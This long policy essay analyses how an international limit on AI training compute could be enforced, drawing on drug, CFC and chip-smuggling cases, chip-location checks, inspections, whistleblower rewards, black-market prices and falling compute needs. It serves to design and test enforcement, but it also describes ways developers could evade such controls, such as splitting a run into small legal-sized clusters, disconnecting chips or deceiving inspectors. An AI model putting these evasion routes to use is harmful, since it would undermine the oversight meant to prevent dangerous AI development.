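Indoor cannabis growers have used large amounts of electricity for decades, and police have learned to look for signs of it. In May 2021, police raided an industrial unit near Birmingham, England, that they suspected was a cannabis farm, partly because a police drone had detected a lot of heat. Inside they found about 100 computers mining bitcoin on stolen electricity.

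Malaysia has the most extensive record of this kind of policing. Its energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that the national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, had found 13,827 premises using power illegally for cryptocurrency mining since 2020. It put the losses at 4.6 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion. The company compares the power leaving a local substation with the total on its customers' meters. If 500 kilowatts go out and the meters record only 400, someone is probably stealing power, since normal losses are much smaller.

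The losses average about 333,000 ringgit per site. At an assumed price of half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, a site that ran for a year would have drawn a steady 76 kilowatts. The electricity company therefore seems able to find sites that draw about as much power as a cluster of 75 H100e, well below the satellite limit, though nobody knows how many it missed. Annual cases rose from 610 in 2018 to 2,397 in 2024, which could be due to more theft or better detection.

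The method detects electricity theft, which an illegal AI developer would have little reason to commit. Electricity is a miner's largest running cost, but a year's power for a cluster of 16 H100s would cost about $21,000 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a small fraction of the price of the chips. If the owner paid the bill, there would be no gap between the substation and meter readings. The electricity company would see only a customer with steady demand, like many of its others.

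The law also restricts what police can do with such clues. In 2001 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Kyllo v. United States* that pointing a heat camera at a home is a search and normally requires a warrant. Officers in that case had scanned an Oregon house where a man was growing more than 100 cannabis plants. A cluster just above the 16 H100e limit could fit in a spare room, so the ruling would protect the smallest sites from a general sweep.

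### Chips that report where they are

Since small sites are so hard to see, it may be easier to follow the chips, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. They add that developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites, which would make the size of any single building a poorer guide. Several remedies follow this approach, but governments and companies have tried few of them on a large scale:

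| Method | Stage reached by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Visits to declared sites | In use, though few |
| Nvidia's location software | In use on more than 100,000 chips |
| Location checks based on signal delay | Prototype on the H100 |
| Official register of every chip and its owner | Proposed |
| Surprise requests to return a chip | Proposed |
| Tamper-proof counters of the work a chip does | No working prototype |

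Most of the other methods would depend on a register. The draft treaty would require each government to list clusters, with the location and serial numbers of their chips, and to update the list at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors had confirmed their destruction. But the draft doesn't require owners to register smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues expect few of these to be unaccounted for once the clusters are listed, which looks optimistic given Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of a million untraced chips.

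Checks based on signal delay work because a signal in optical fibre covers only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a trusted server in Singapore within five milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. It could be in Malaysia but not in China. A slow answer shows much less, because a busy network could have delayed it.

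Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that the chip's software would cost less than $1 million to develop and that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They rate the method as highly effective but warn that a capable opponent could interfere with the network or the servers. It also works only while a chip is running and connected, so it would not detect a theft from a warehouse. If an illegal developer cut a chip off from the internet, it would stop answering, but this would be suspicious only to someone with a register showing that the chip should answer.

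Some chips will go silent because of ordinary faults. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an owner of 2,000 chips would lose about nine a year, so hundreds going silent would call for an explanation.

Nvidia's own system, Fleet Intelligence, estimates where chips are from network delays and other data that they report. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes it as software that customers install themselves. Nvidia first required it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool at some specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States and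 would check sites after delivery. By then the tool covered 100,000 chips, about one in 200 of the AI chips shipped by the end of 2025. Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, called the location-check requirements in a proposed law, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the checks were feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to questions about his account. The company's decision to require its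 own software suggests that he was right about the technology, at least for customers who cooperate.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The committee version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, and lets the department choose which kind. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post that quotes the text, objects that periodic inspections could satisfy the act. A company that knows roughly when inspectors will come can prepare for them. The act also covers only chips sent abroad, whereas a compute limit would have to cover American owners too, and they are likely to object more strongly than the operators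 of a data centre in Johor.

### Inspectors and informers

Avellar and Grunewald consider inspections the best-established way to confirm where chips are, but too expensive to use everywhere. Nvidia has stepped up its own inspections. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) describes a report that the company sent field inspectors to customers and telephoned them to check that their businesses were genuine. Inspectors can be deceived by false identities as well as by replica servers. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say, one defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming the identity of everyone present.

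Another proposal would let officials check chips without travelling to them. An official would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If a company had secretly sold a tenth of its chips, a random sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one that it couldn't produce. Officials could lend a replacement while they examined a chip, but embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

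All these methods test only chips that someone has declared. In the 1980s, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited declared nuclear sites in Iraq and missed a secret weapons programme. The agency later began to assess everything it knew about a country, and inspectors of computing could do something similar. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) describes a buyer that lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space its servers needed. Anyone who compares chip orders with electricity contracts can notice such a shortfall without knowing where the servers went.

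People who work at a hidden site may be the best source of information about it. If each worker has a 1% chance of reporting the site in a given year, independently of the others, a site with 200 workers has an 87% chance of being reported within the year, and a site with ten has about a 10% chance. Here too, the authorities have less of an advantage against smaller sites. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for catching a government that hides chips from other governments, because even a secret state project needs many people, but as only somewhat useful for domestic police.

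Rewards could raise the 1%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. A Senate bill introduced in 2025, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would apply the same percentages to export fines. An informer would get between $25 million and $76 million from a penalty like the $252 million one against Applied Materials. A share of the fine might be worth nothing if the offender is a shell company with 100 chips and no other assets, so a fixed payment per chip recovered would suit small sites better. Drug police already pay informers, but many of them are offenders themselves, and few drug gangs employ engineers who could easily earn a good living elsewhere.

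### What a trial could settle

People who think police can't stop a profitable trade can point to the return of cryptocurrency mining in China, where the state watches its citizens closely and owns the electricity grid. Those who think imperfect policing is still worthwhile can reply that the ban drove much of the business abroad, and that fear of discovery should keep illegal AI clusters small and slow. Supporters of source control would blame the manufacturers, because China banned mining but let Canaan and its competitors keep making the machines. They would focus on registering chips and treat the million or so untraced ones as a one-time problem.

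Governments could test these claims before any treaty exists. One team would install legal chips in ordinary buildings, with the owners' consent, in groups of 16, 100 and 1,000 H100e. A second team, with the powers of a national police force but no knowledge of the sites, would have the 120 days allowed by the draft treaty to find the chips. With 40 sites of each size, the organisers could measure a success rate of 50% to within about 15 percentage points. They would also record how many buildings without hidden chips the searchers entered, and whether each discovery came from sales records, electricity data, satellites or a tip.

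If the searchers found most of the clusters of 100 through sales records, source control would look practical even for small sites. If they found few of the clusters of 100 but most of the clusters of 1,000, police could keep illegal sites small without eliminating them. Failing to find the clusters of 1,000 would favour the pessimists, because a cluster of that size can complete a prohibited training run in 12 days. For the test to be fair to the police, the organisers would have to give the hidden sites enough staff to run them and allow the searchers to offer rewards.

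## Who would buy, and what they could buy legally

Hiding a cluster is worth the trouble only if someone wants computing that no legal supplier will provide. Drug dealers have many customers who cannot buy legally, since there are few lawful sources outside medicine and a few legal cannabis markets. UNODC estimated that 292 million people used an illegal drug in 2022 and that 64 million of them had a drug use disorder, such as dependence.

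### Drug users and chip buyers

AI chips have far fewer buyers than illegal drugs do, and those buyers are much larger. A drug user pays cash for a few doses, while a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $550,000 in the United States. A second ChinaTalk article, on what Chinese users need, assumed that about twenty organisations in China train AI systems on a large scale: five big technology companies, ten mid-sized laboratories, and five bodies that belong to the state or work closely with the military.

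Most organisations of this kind have accounts, premises and reputations to protect. In April 2026, The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reported that many Chinese technology companies avoided keeping Nvidia hardware on their books because they feared American sanctions. Few cocaine users have a comparable worry. But the same companies' need for computing was helping to raise black-market prices, and some firms that could not afford a server were looking to rent one. Having a reputation to protect may therefore affect who owns smuggled chips more than who uses them.

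Other buyers have less to lose. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* describes a Shenzhen dealer who says some of his clients come from Russia and Iran, which the American rules also bar from buying the servers.

Companies' demand for chips can be strong even though they do not suffer withdrawal, because they buy chips to sell something else and will pay any price that their own customers will cover. Three Chinese developers reported that use of their AI models in February and March 2026 was up to six or seven times as high as in December. But companies are not attached to a particular chip and will switch to a legal one if it does the job more cheaply, while a person dependent on heroin finds it much harder to switch.

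### How far demand falls when the price rises

Becker and colleagues used a price elasticity of about −0.5 for illegal drugs but did not trust it. Researchers have since published many more estimates, which still disagree. Gallet (2014), in *Can Price Get the Monkey Off Our Back?*, compared 462 estimates and found that demand for cannabis responds less to price than demand for cocaine or heroin. The estimates also varied with the method, including whether a study measured short-run or long-run demand.

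An Australian review, *The price elasticity of demand for illicit drugs*, found that a 10% price increase reduces demand by about 9% on average, an elasticity of −0.9. Demand for amphetamine-type drugs responded most to price, though few studies covered them. The reference site Drug Policy Facts gives smaller elasticities, −0.5 for cocaine and cannabis and −0.3 for heroin. *The Demand for Illicit Drugs*, which used a survey of 49,802 Americans, estimated heroin's elasticity at −0.8 to −0.9, but it measured only how many people use the drug, not how much they use. Household surveys miss many of the heaviest users, who buy most of the heroin.

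The choice of elasticity matters for the argument that policing helps fund the trade. At −0.3, doubling the price cuts consumption by 19% and raises buyers' spending by 62%. At −0.9, consumption falls by 46% and spending rises by only 7%, so stricter enforcement would bring dealers little extra money.

No one has a comparable figure for banned computing. Prices at least are easier to find than they were. The asking price of a B300 server in China has risen as follows, converting at seven yuan to the dollar:

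| Date | Asking price in China | Premium over the US price |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan | about 15% |
| April 2026 | 5.5–7 million yuan | 40–80% |
| September 2026 | over 15 million yuan | about 290% |
| 10 October 2026 | 17 million yuan or more | about 340% |
| Late November 2026 | $3–3.4 million | 450–520% |

The April to October figures come from *倒卖B300* (2026), a report in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), and the November figures come from Tom's Hardware. From September on, the premiums are far above the 50% to 100% that smugglers charged on earlier deals. If the smuggler in the earlier break-even example could really sell at five times the legal price, he would break even with a 60% chance of being caught, up from 27% at twice the price.

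An asking price does not show that a server was sold. Caijing follows a broker who flew to Shenzhen in August to look for B300s. One evening he found forty or fifty people in a hotel lobby and on the street outside, all middlemen like him with no servers to sell. Two months later he had not closed a deal. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* also warns that many of the people advertising servers may be middlemen or scammers.

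Estimating an elasticity also requires knowing how many chips were sold at each price while other influences on demand stayed the same. Nobody knows how many B300s changed hands, and demand for AI was growing quickly. The Standard's sources attributed much of the price increase up to April to scarcity after the Supermicro prosecution, which suggests that policing can make chips harder to get. Above all, no country yet forbids large training runs. Every buyer so far has wanted chips that their own government lets them use, so we can't tell from these sales what people would pay to use them illegally.

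### When a banned product has a legal substitute

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a good example of a banned product with legal substitutes. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators and car air conditioners and to make plastic foam, but scientists discovered that they destroy the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, rich countries had to stop nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

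CFC smuggling into the United States grew rapidly in the mid-1990s. A federal tax had reached $5.35 a pound by 1995, so evading it saved a smuggler almost $12,000 a tonne. Tens of millions of American cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12, and factories in Russia, China and India were still making it. Smugglers labelled new gas as recycled, which importers could bring in legally, or declared it as cargo bound for another country. Estimates of the illegal trade at the time reached 10,000 tonnes a year or more, and officials in Miami reportedly considered CFCs the port's most valuable contraband after drugs.

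The trade had faded by the early 2000s. Federal enforcement led to dozens of convictions, but demand was also falling. New cars used a different gas, and a garage could convert an old one, usually for a few hundred dollars. Drivers wanted cool air and had no reason to care which gas provided it. Donor countries also paid Russia to close its CFC factories, which it did by the end of 2000. No one has measured how much each change contributed to the decline.

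Chinese foam factories later returned to using CFC-11, a banned gas. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that atmospheric CFC-11 had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. That implied an extra 13,000 tonnes of emissions a year, an increase of about a quarter, while governments were reporting almost no production. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) then used air measurements from South Korea and Japan and wind models to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the annual increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

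The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. They had a legal alternative, HCFC-141b, but the Montreal Protocol was phasing that out too, and traders said it had become scarce and expensive. The Chinese government inspected more than a thousand companies, destroyed illegal production sites and prosecuted some offenders. By 2019 CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had dropped to about 5,000 tonnes a year, roughly 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 level. The timing suggests that enforcement worked after outsiders exposed the problem.

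A legal substitute can shrink a black market, but only while the substitute remains cheap and available. Governments that tighten a treaty in stages may create new smugglers by restricting the legal substitute that buyers had relied on.

### What happened when H20 sales stopped

American policy on the H20 is a rough test for chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after Washington tightened its export rules in 2023. It had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power, but its fast memory access made it well suited to inference, or running trained AI models. Chinese companies had bought almost 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, according to ChinaTalk. Epoch AI values these imports at almost $18 billion.

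Washington then blocked further sales, and Nvidia said it would take a $5.5 billion charge, Fortune (2025) reported. The $1 billion of black-market sales that the *Financial Times* documented took place over the next three months. Black-market trade slowed when Nvidia announced in July that licences would resume, though some buyers still wanted the faster B200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*.

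This is what one would expect if legal H20s could replace smuggled B200s for some work. But the evidence is only a few weeks of traders' impressions, and some buyers may have been waiting to see whether the licences came through. The test also ended early because China itself restricted H20 imports. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from an American think tank that opposed the sales, says the apparent aim was to make companies buy Chinese chips. Epoch AI does not know whether the black market then recovered.

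Smuggling replaced only part of the lost sales. Chinese companies had been spending about $3.6 billion a quarter on H20s, more than three times what the *Financial Times* could document on the black market during the ban. The reporters certainly missed some smuggling, and some of what they found would have happened anyway. Many buyers probably used chips they already had, rented computing or went without.

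Beijing has also contributed to unmet demand in 2026. Washington again allowed some advanced chips into China, but the two governments disagreed about the terms, and Chinese customs held up approved shipments. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that buyers turned to modified gaming cards and to servers built around the A100, a chip then five years old. The A100 servers roughly tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. By ChinaTalk's conversion, that is about $32,500 per H100e, slightly more than a new H100 cost in 2025.

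### Rented computing and Chinese chips

Chinese companies had two other legal options, renting chips abroad and buying Chinese ones. ChinaTalk estimated in 2026 how much computing power they could draw on from each source:

| Source | H100e | 90% interval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
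| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |

By these figures, legal sources supplied about five sixths of the total. Epoch AI's estimate that smuggling provided a third of China's computing power is higher partly because it excludes rented chips. The figure for renting is the least certain in the table because cloud companies don't disclose how much they sell to Chinese customers.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between China and foreign data centres. This reason seems weak, since the chips that need fast connections to one another sit in the same building, and engineers can supervise the run from another continent. China's restrictions on sending personal data abroad may be a bigger obstacle. If so, rented chips were a good substitute for smuggled ones in many kinds of training as well as in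 everyday use.

The American rule of November 2026 restricts that substitute. According to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten, the ceiling of about 750 H100s applies across linked data centres, so a customer can't avoid it by spreading the work over connected sites. Operators that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA, and the rule exempts the systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products or videos.

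If a tenth of the rented computing in ChinaTalk's estimate moved to the black market, buyers would want another 100,000 H100e, about a fifth of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in 2025. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that the company GPU Mart linked a surge in B300 sales to the rule. But the price had already quadrupled by 10 October, more than a month before the rule came out, so the rule can explain only the latest part of the increase.

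Chinese chips are an inferior replacement, and there aren't enough of them. IFP calculates that the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, the best Chinese chip in late 2025, and 50% more memory bandwidth. Huawei's software also fails more often, especially in large clusters, and developers have trained Chinese models overwhelmingly on American chips. Still, when smuggled supply dried up in 2026, some of China's largest technology companies rushed to get Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China*. A new AI model had given reason to think these chips could perform very well.

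### Who would remain under a compute limit

Under export controls, a Chinese hospital that wants AI to read X-rays competes for chips with a laboratory that wants to build the most powerful AI in the world. A compute limit that permitted ordinary AI use would let the hospital buy what it needs legally, leaving only the laboratory as a customer for smugglers.

ChinaTalk's estimates imply that running existing models in China takes about 237,000 H100e working around the clock, or 2.1 billion chip-hours a year, while training takes about 300 million. A limit on training would therefore leave roughly seven eighths of this work legal. The estimates involve a good deal of guesswork, but even if training's share were twice as large, most chip use would still be legal. The most likely buyers of illegal computing would be some of the twenty or so organisations that train large models.

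An illegal developer would also have trouble selling the product. Cocaine users know they are buying cocaine, but a company that suddenly offered a far better AI system than anyone could legally train would attract investigators. The risk of investigation would discourage ordinary businesses more than a government, a hedge fund or a criminal group that could profit from using the system in secret.

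The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would nevertheless create some new buyers, because it restricts who may hold chips as well as what they do with them. A bank with 50 H100e would have to move them into a monitored site, and might object to foreign inspectors near its data. If renting from such a site were slow, expensive or insecure, the bank might quietly keep its own cluster for innocent work. Such organisations could outnumber the developers of banned systems by thousands to one, and police would struggle to tell the two apart. Good, cheap monitored computing would give these organisations a legal alternative, as the new refrigerant did for drivers.

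A limit could also become stricter over time. Aaron Scher, a MIRI researcher who co-wrote the draft, described an earlier version in a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* He said it would allow the use of existing models and small experiments because, to his knowledge, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. If someone had, the limit would have to be stricter. Governments would then have to restrict inference too, and the hospital could become a buyer of smuggled computing.

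### Why chips are harder to control than uranium

People who favour a compute limit often cite uranium controls as a precedent. Their critics reply that bulk uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so governments can monitor the mines, enrichment plants and reactors without monitoring how people use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, including medical research, translation and film effects, and the critics fear that whoever had to check them all would gain dangerous power over private life.

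Legitimate uses for AI chips increase the number of people who want them and give smugglers an innocent explanation for every shipment. But they also allow a treaty to meet most buyers' needs legally, which is impossible with heroin.

That depends on separating permitted work from banned work without reading everyone's data. Scher suggests slowing the connections between groups of chips, because answering users' questions needs little traffic between groups but a large training run needs a lot. He admits that the idea is at an early stage and could fail if developers learn to train over slow connections. American officials tried something similar during Prohibition. They made manufacturers add poisons to industrial alcohol so that factories could buy it but nobody would drink it, and bootleggers hired chemists to take the poisons out.

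### Whether the danger would deter buyers

Scher concedes that AI is harder to restrict than CFCs because more money is at stake. He puts the CFC market at about $10 billion around the time of the Montreal Protocol and notes that Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in 2025. Those figures compare annual sales with a company's value, and he estimates the gap between the industries at only about thirtyfold. He adds that the perceived benefits of AI could be very high and that people do not yet see it as dangerous in the way they see nuclear or biological weapons.

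He replies that nuclear weapons give a country an advantage over its enemies, but a superintelligence it can't control would destroy that country along with them. On this view, anyone who understood the product would refuse to buy it at any price.

The reply works only on buyers who believe the danger is real, and developers can doubt that as easily as governments can. To someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, a ban makes a training run more valuable, because it is a chance to get ahead while law-abiding competitors stand still. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, and even developers who believe in the danger can persuade themselves that it is far away.

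Believing that AI is dangerous has not been enough to stop companies from building it so far. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies went on building more powerful systems. Some of them have argued that if they stopped, less careful rivals would take the lead. A limit that visibly bound those rivals would weaken this excuse.

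The most confident developer would still be the main concern. Suppose that each of twenty organisations independently has a 5% chance of being run by people who dismiss the danger and are willing to break the law. There is then a 64% chance that at least one of them is. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever underestimates the risk most.

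Scher's argument may do more to discourage employees. A reckless director needs chip installers, engineers and programmers, and any of them who thinks the project could kill their family has a strong reason to report it, even without a reward. Few people in the cocaine trade have had such a personal reason to call the police.

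## How much leakage a limit can survive

How much illegal trade a government can tolerate depends on what it wants a ban to prevent. One more cocaine dealer makes little difference to a drug ban, but one reckless organisation could defeat the purpose of a compute limit.

### Two ways that harm can grow

The harm from drugs is roughly proportional to the amount people take, so police who halve the trade prevent something like half of the harm. If a ban mostly deters occasional users, harm falls by less than consumption, because heavy users suffer most of the harm. But stopping any shipment still does some good, and one that gets through doesn't cancel the benefit of stopping the others.

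A compute limit meant to prevent human extinction has to deal with threshold harm, meaning that illegal computing does little damage until one group has enough to build a dangerous system, and then the damage could be total. Scher and colleagues write that such a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They contrast this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which probably kept the number of nuclear states down even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all got the bomb, a record that would count as failure for a treaty on superintelligence.

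The threshold may lie below superintelligence. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, could substantially help someone build a system that would, or could do either after modification. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, adds that crossing the threshold would be very hard to reverse. Training a leading system may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterward. The largest openly published models are about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Police who raided a secret cluster a day after training ended could seize every chip and still not know who had a copy of the model.

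Each chip that American export controls keep from Chinese developers slows them a little, so the harm from smuggling is roughly proportional to the number of chips smuggled. The same is true when a government limits computing to slow job losses. Keeping AI from helping terrorists make a biological weapon is closer to the threshold case, since one capable model in the wrong hands may be enough. Scher and colleagues expect their draft to reduce all these risks, so the same amount of smuggling could defeat some of its aims but not others.

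Partial policing can still help against threshold harm. Suppose twenty groups have enough chips and each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 33%, which falls to 18% if police break up half the groups. If each group's chance were 20%, the same policing would cut the total risk only from 99% to 89%. Halving the number of cheating groups is therefore worth nearly as much as halving drug use when each group is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but very little when most of them would.

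### The price of one illegal training run

An H100 can do almost 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format and about twice as many in the 8-bit format. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and count half of the maximum, which gives about 10^15 useful operations a second. The time a run takes, in seconds, is then

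T = FLOP / (number of H100s × 10^15)

A thousand chips would therefore reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a little under 12 days. Sixteen chips would need about two years to reach the ceiling, and about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues call this pace realistic but optimistic. At half that pace, a thousand chips would need 23 days to reach the ceiling.

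At the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 chips, 1,000 chips cost about $31 million. If police seize half of what the group buys, it has to buy 2,000 chips, for about $63 million, to end up with 1,000. Police would have to seize 97% to raise the cost to $1 billion. Electricity for the 12-day run would add only about $42,000.

Smuggled chips have usually sold for 1.5 to 2 times the legal price, according to Epoch AI. At that markup, the bill would be $47 million to $63 million. The markup already pays smugglers for the chips they expect to lose, so a buyer should not double the price again to allow for seizures. If H100s carried the markup that sellers were asking for B300 servers in November 2026, the bill would be $170 million to $195 million. Many governments and large companies could afford that, but few criminal gangs could.

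A thousand chips are about 0.15% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China. Nine of the twelve alleged cases behind that estimate involved more than a thousand chips. One vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

Having to gather chips does give the police more chances to catch a group. A group that ordered 250 at a time would need four orders. If each had a one in four chance of discovery, which is Epoch AI's guess for smuggling in general, the group would escape notice 32% of the time. With orders of 50, it would need twenty and would escape notice only 0.3% of the time. But a large order can attract attention too. One broker's $120 million order led Nvidia to inspect the site, though Epoch AI still lists the 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions. The police also have to discover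 the smuggling before the run ends, and many smuggling cases were discovered months or years later.

### Smuggled chips pile up

People consume cocaine soon after it arrives, so the amount available depends on recent smuggling. Smuggled chips accumulate, so a group that got 20 a month past the police would have 1,000 after 50 months, even if no single delivery looked important.

Ageing limits the stock to the number of chips arriving each year times the number of years a chip lasts. If every chip failed after exactly four years, the same group would level off at 960, short of a thousand. Scher and colleagues say that the life cycle of AI chips is typically only a few years, but commercial owners often replace chips that still work. The supercomputing centre's replacement rate of about 0.45% a year is better evidence of how often chips break down. At that rate the group would lose about nine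 chips in 50 months. If chips failed twenty times as often, it would need about 13 more months to reach a thousand. Without the maker's repairs or good cooling, hidden chips might well fail faster, but there is little evidence on how long they would last.

Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban may stockpile chips before it takes effect, while they can still buy them legally. A long negotiation would give them time to do so.

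### The computing needed keeps falling

The common estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year comes from Anson Ho and colleagues' study of models released between 2012 and 2023. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, at that rate, a system that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

Newer estimates are mostly higher and vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly fall of 16 to 60 times for models from 2023 to 2025, including the refinement that follows main training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay, gives a best guess of ten times, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. It reports that the error bars on published estimates run from 1.1 to 300.

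One reason for the spread is that companies rarely publish how much computing they used. Ability tests also stop being useful once most models pass them, and some developers train their models to do well on tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead measured how much more capable models became each year for the same amount of training. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale, with a median of about 0.4.

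The disagreement makes a large difference to a treaty. Suppose negotiators set the ceiling at a tenth or a hundredth of the amount that would produce a dangerous system. Without restrictions on research, that margin would disappear as follows:

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Where the figure comes from | Tenfold margin lasts | Hundredfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Bottom of the published error bars | 24 years | 48 years |
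| 2 times | Bottom of Epoch AI's 80% range | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60 times | Top of MIRI's range | 7 months | 13 months |

The draft treaty would ban much of the research behind these trends. If that slowed the yearly fall to a factor of 1.2, a hundredfold margin would last 25 years. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design used in today's language models cut the computing needed about sevenfold by itself.

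Limiting chips might also slow the fall. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with an older design in small experiments. According to Epoch AI, the transformer needed about 6 times less computing at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Some apparently steady progress may therefore come from larger training runs making better use of a few old ideas, and it would slow if the runs stopped growing. This is far from certain, because the largest experiment used only a millionth of the draft treaty's ceiling.

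Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is less hopeful about limiting chips alone. He listed 36 improvements that went into two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing each took to develop. Researchers with no more than eight H100s could have developed half of the improvements. The draft would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring.

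A developer who breaks a limit would also lack some of the help that developers have now. Part of the measured progress comes from distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training computation. If the limit had held until then, there would be no dangerous system for the developer to copy, though they could still train on the output of existing, weaker models.

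The legal allowance would also permit more capable models as training came to need less computation. Sixteen H100s running for a year perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If training efficiency tripled every year, after four years that computation would achieve what takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP today, more than ten times what DeepSeek-V3 used. In an emergency, the draft lets the head of its technical body lower the thresholds immediately, for thirty days unless the United States and China agree to extend the change. But lower thresholds would bring smaller sites under the ban, and those are the hardest for police to detect.

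### What a cheat still needs

A thousand chips scattered across a hundred cities are not a working cluster, and the draft is meant to prevent them from being combined into one. It counts separate groups of chips as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they work on a job together, and it limits both the memory and the speed of the chips that anyone may hold without monitoring.

This defence rests on how developers train their largest models today, and those methods are changing. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on machines spread over three continents, each containing eight H100s. By the usual rule of thumb, the run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the draft's reporting threshold but only about 6% of its ceiling. A cheat could split a thousand chips into 63 groups of 16 or fewer, each small enough to be legal if it worked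 alone. Barnett suggests tighter limits on memory and on unmonitored clusters, and having internet companies look for suspicious traffic, though he thinks capable opponents might evade the traffic checks.

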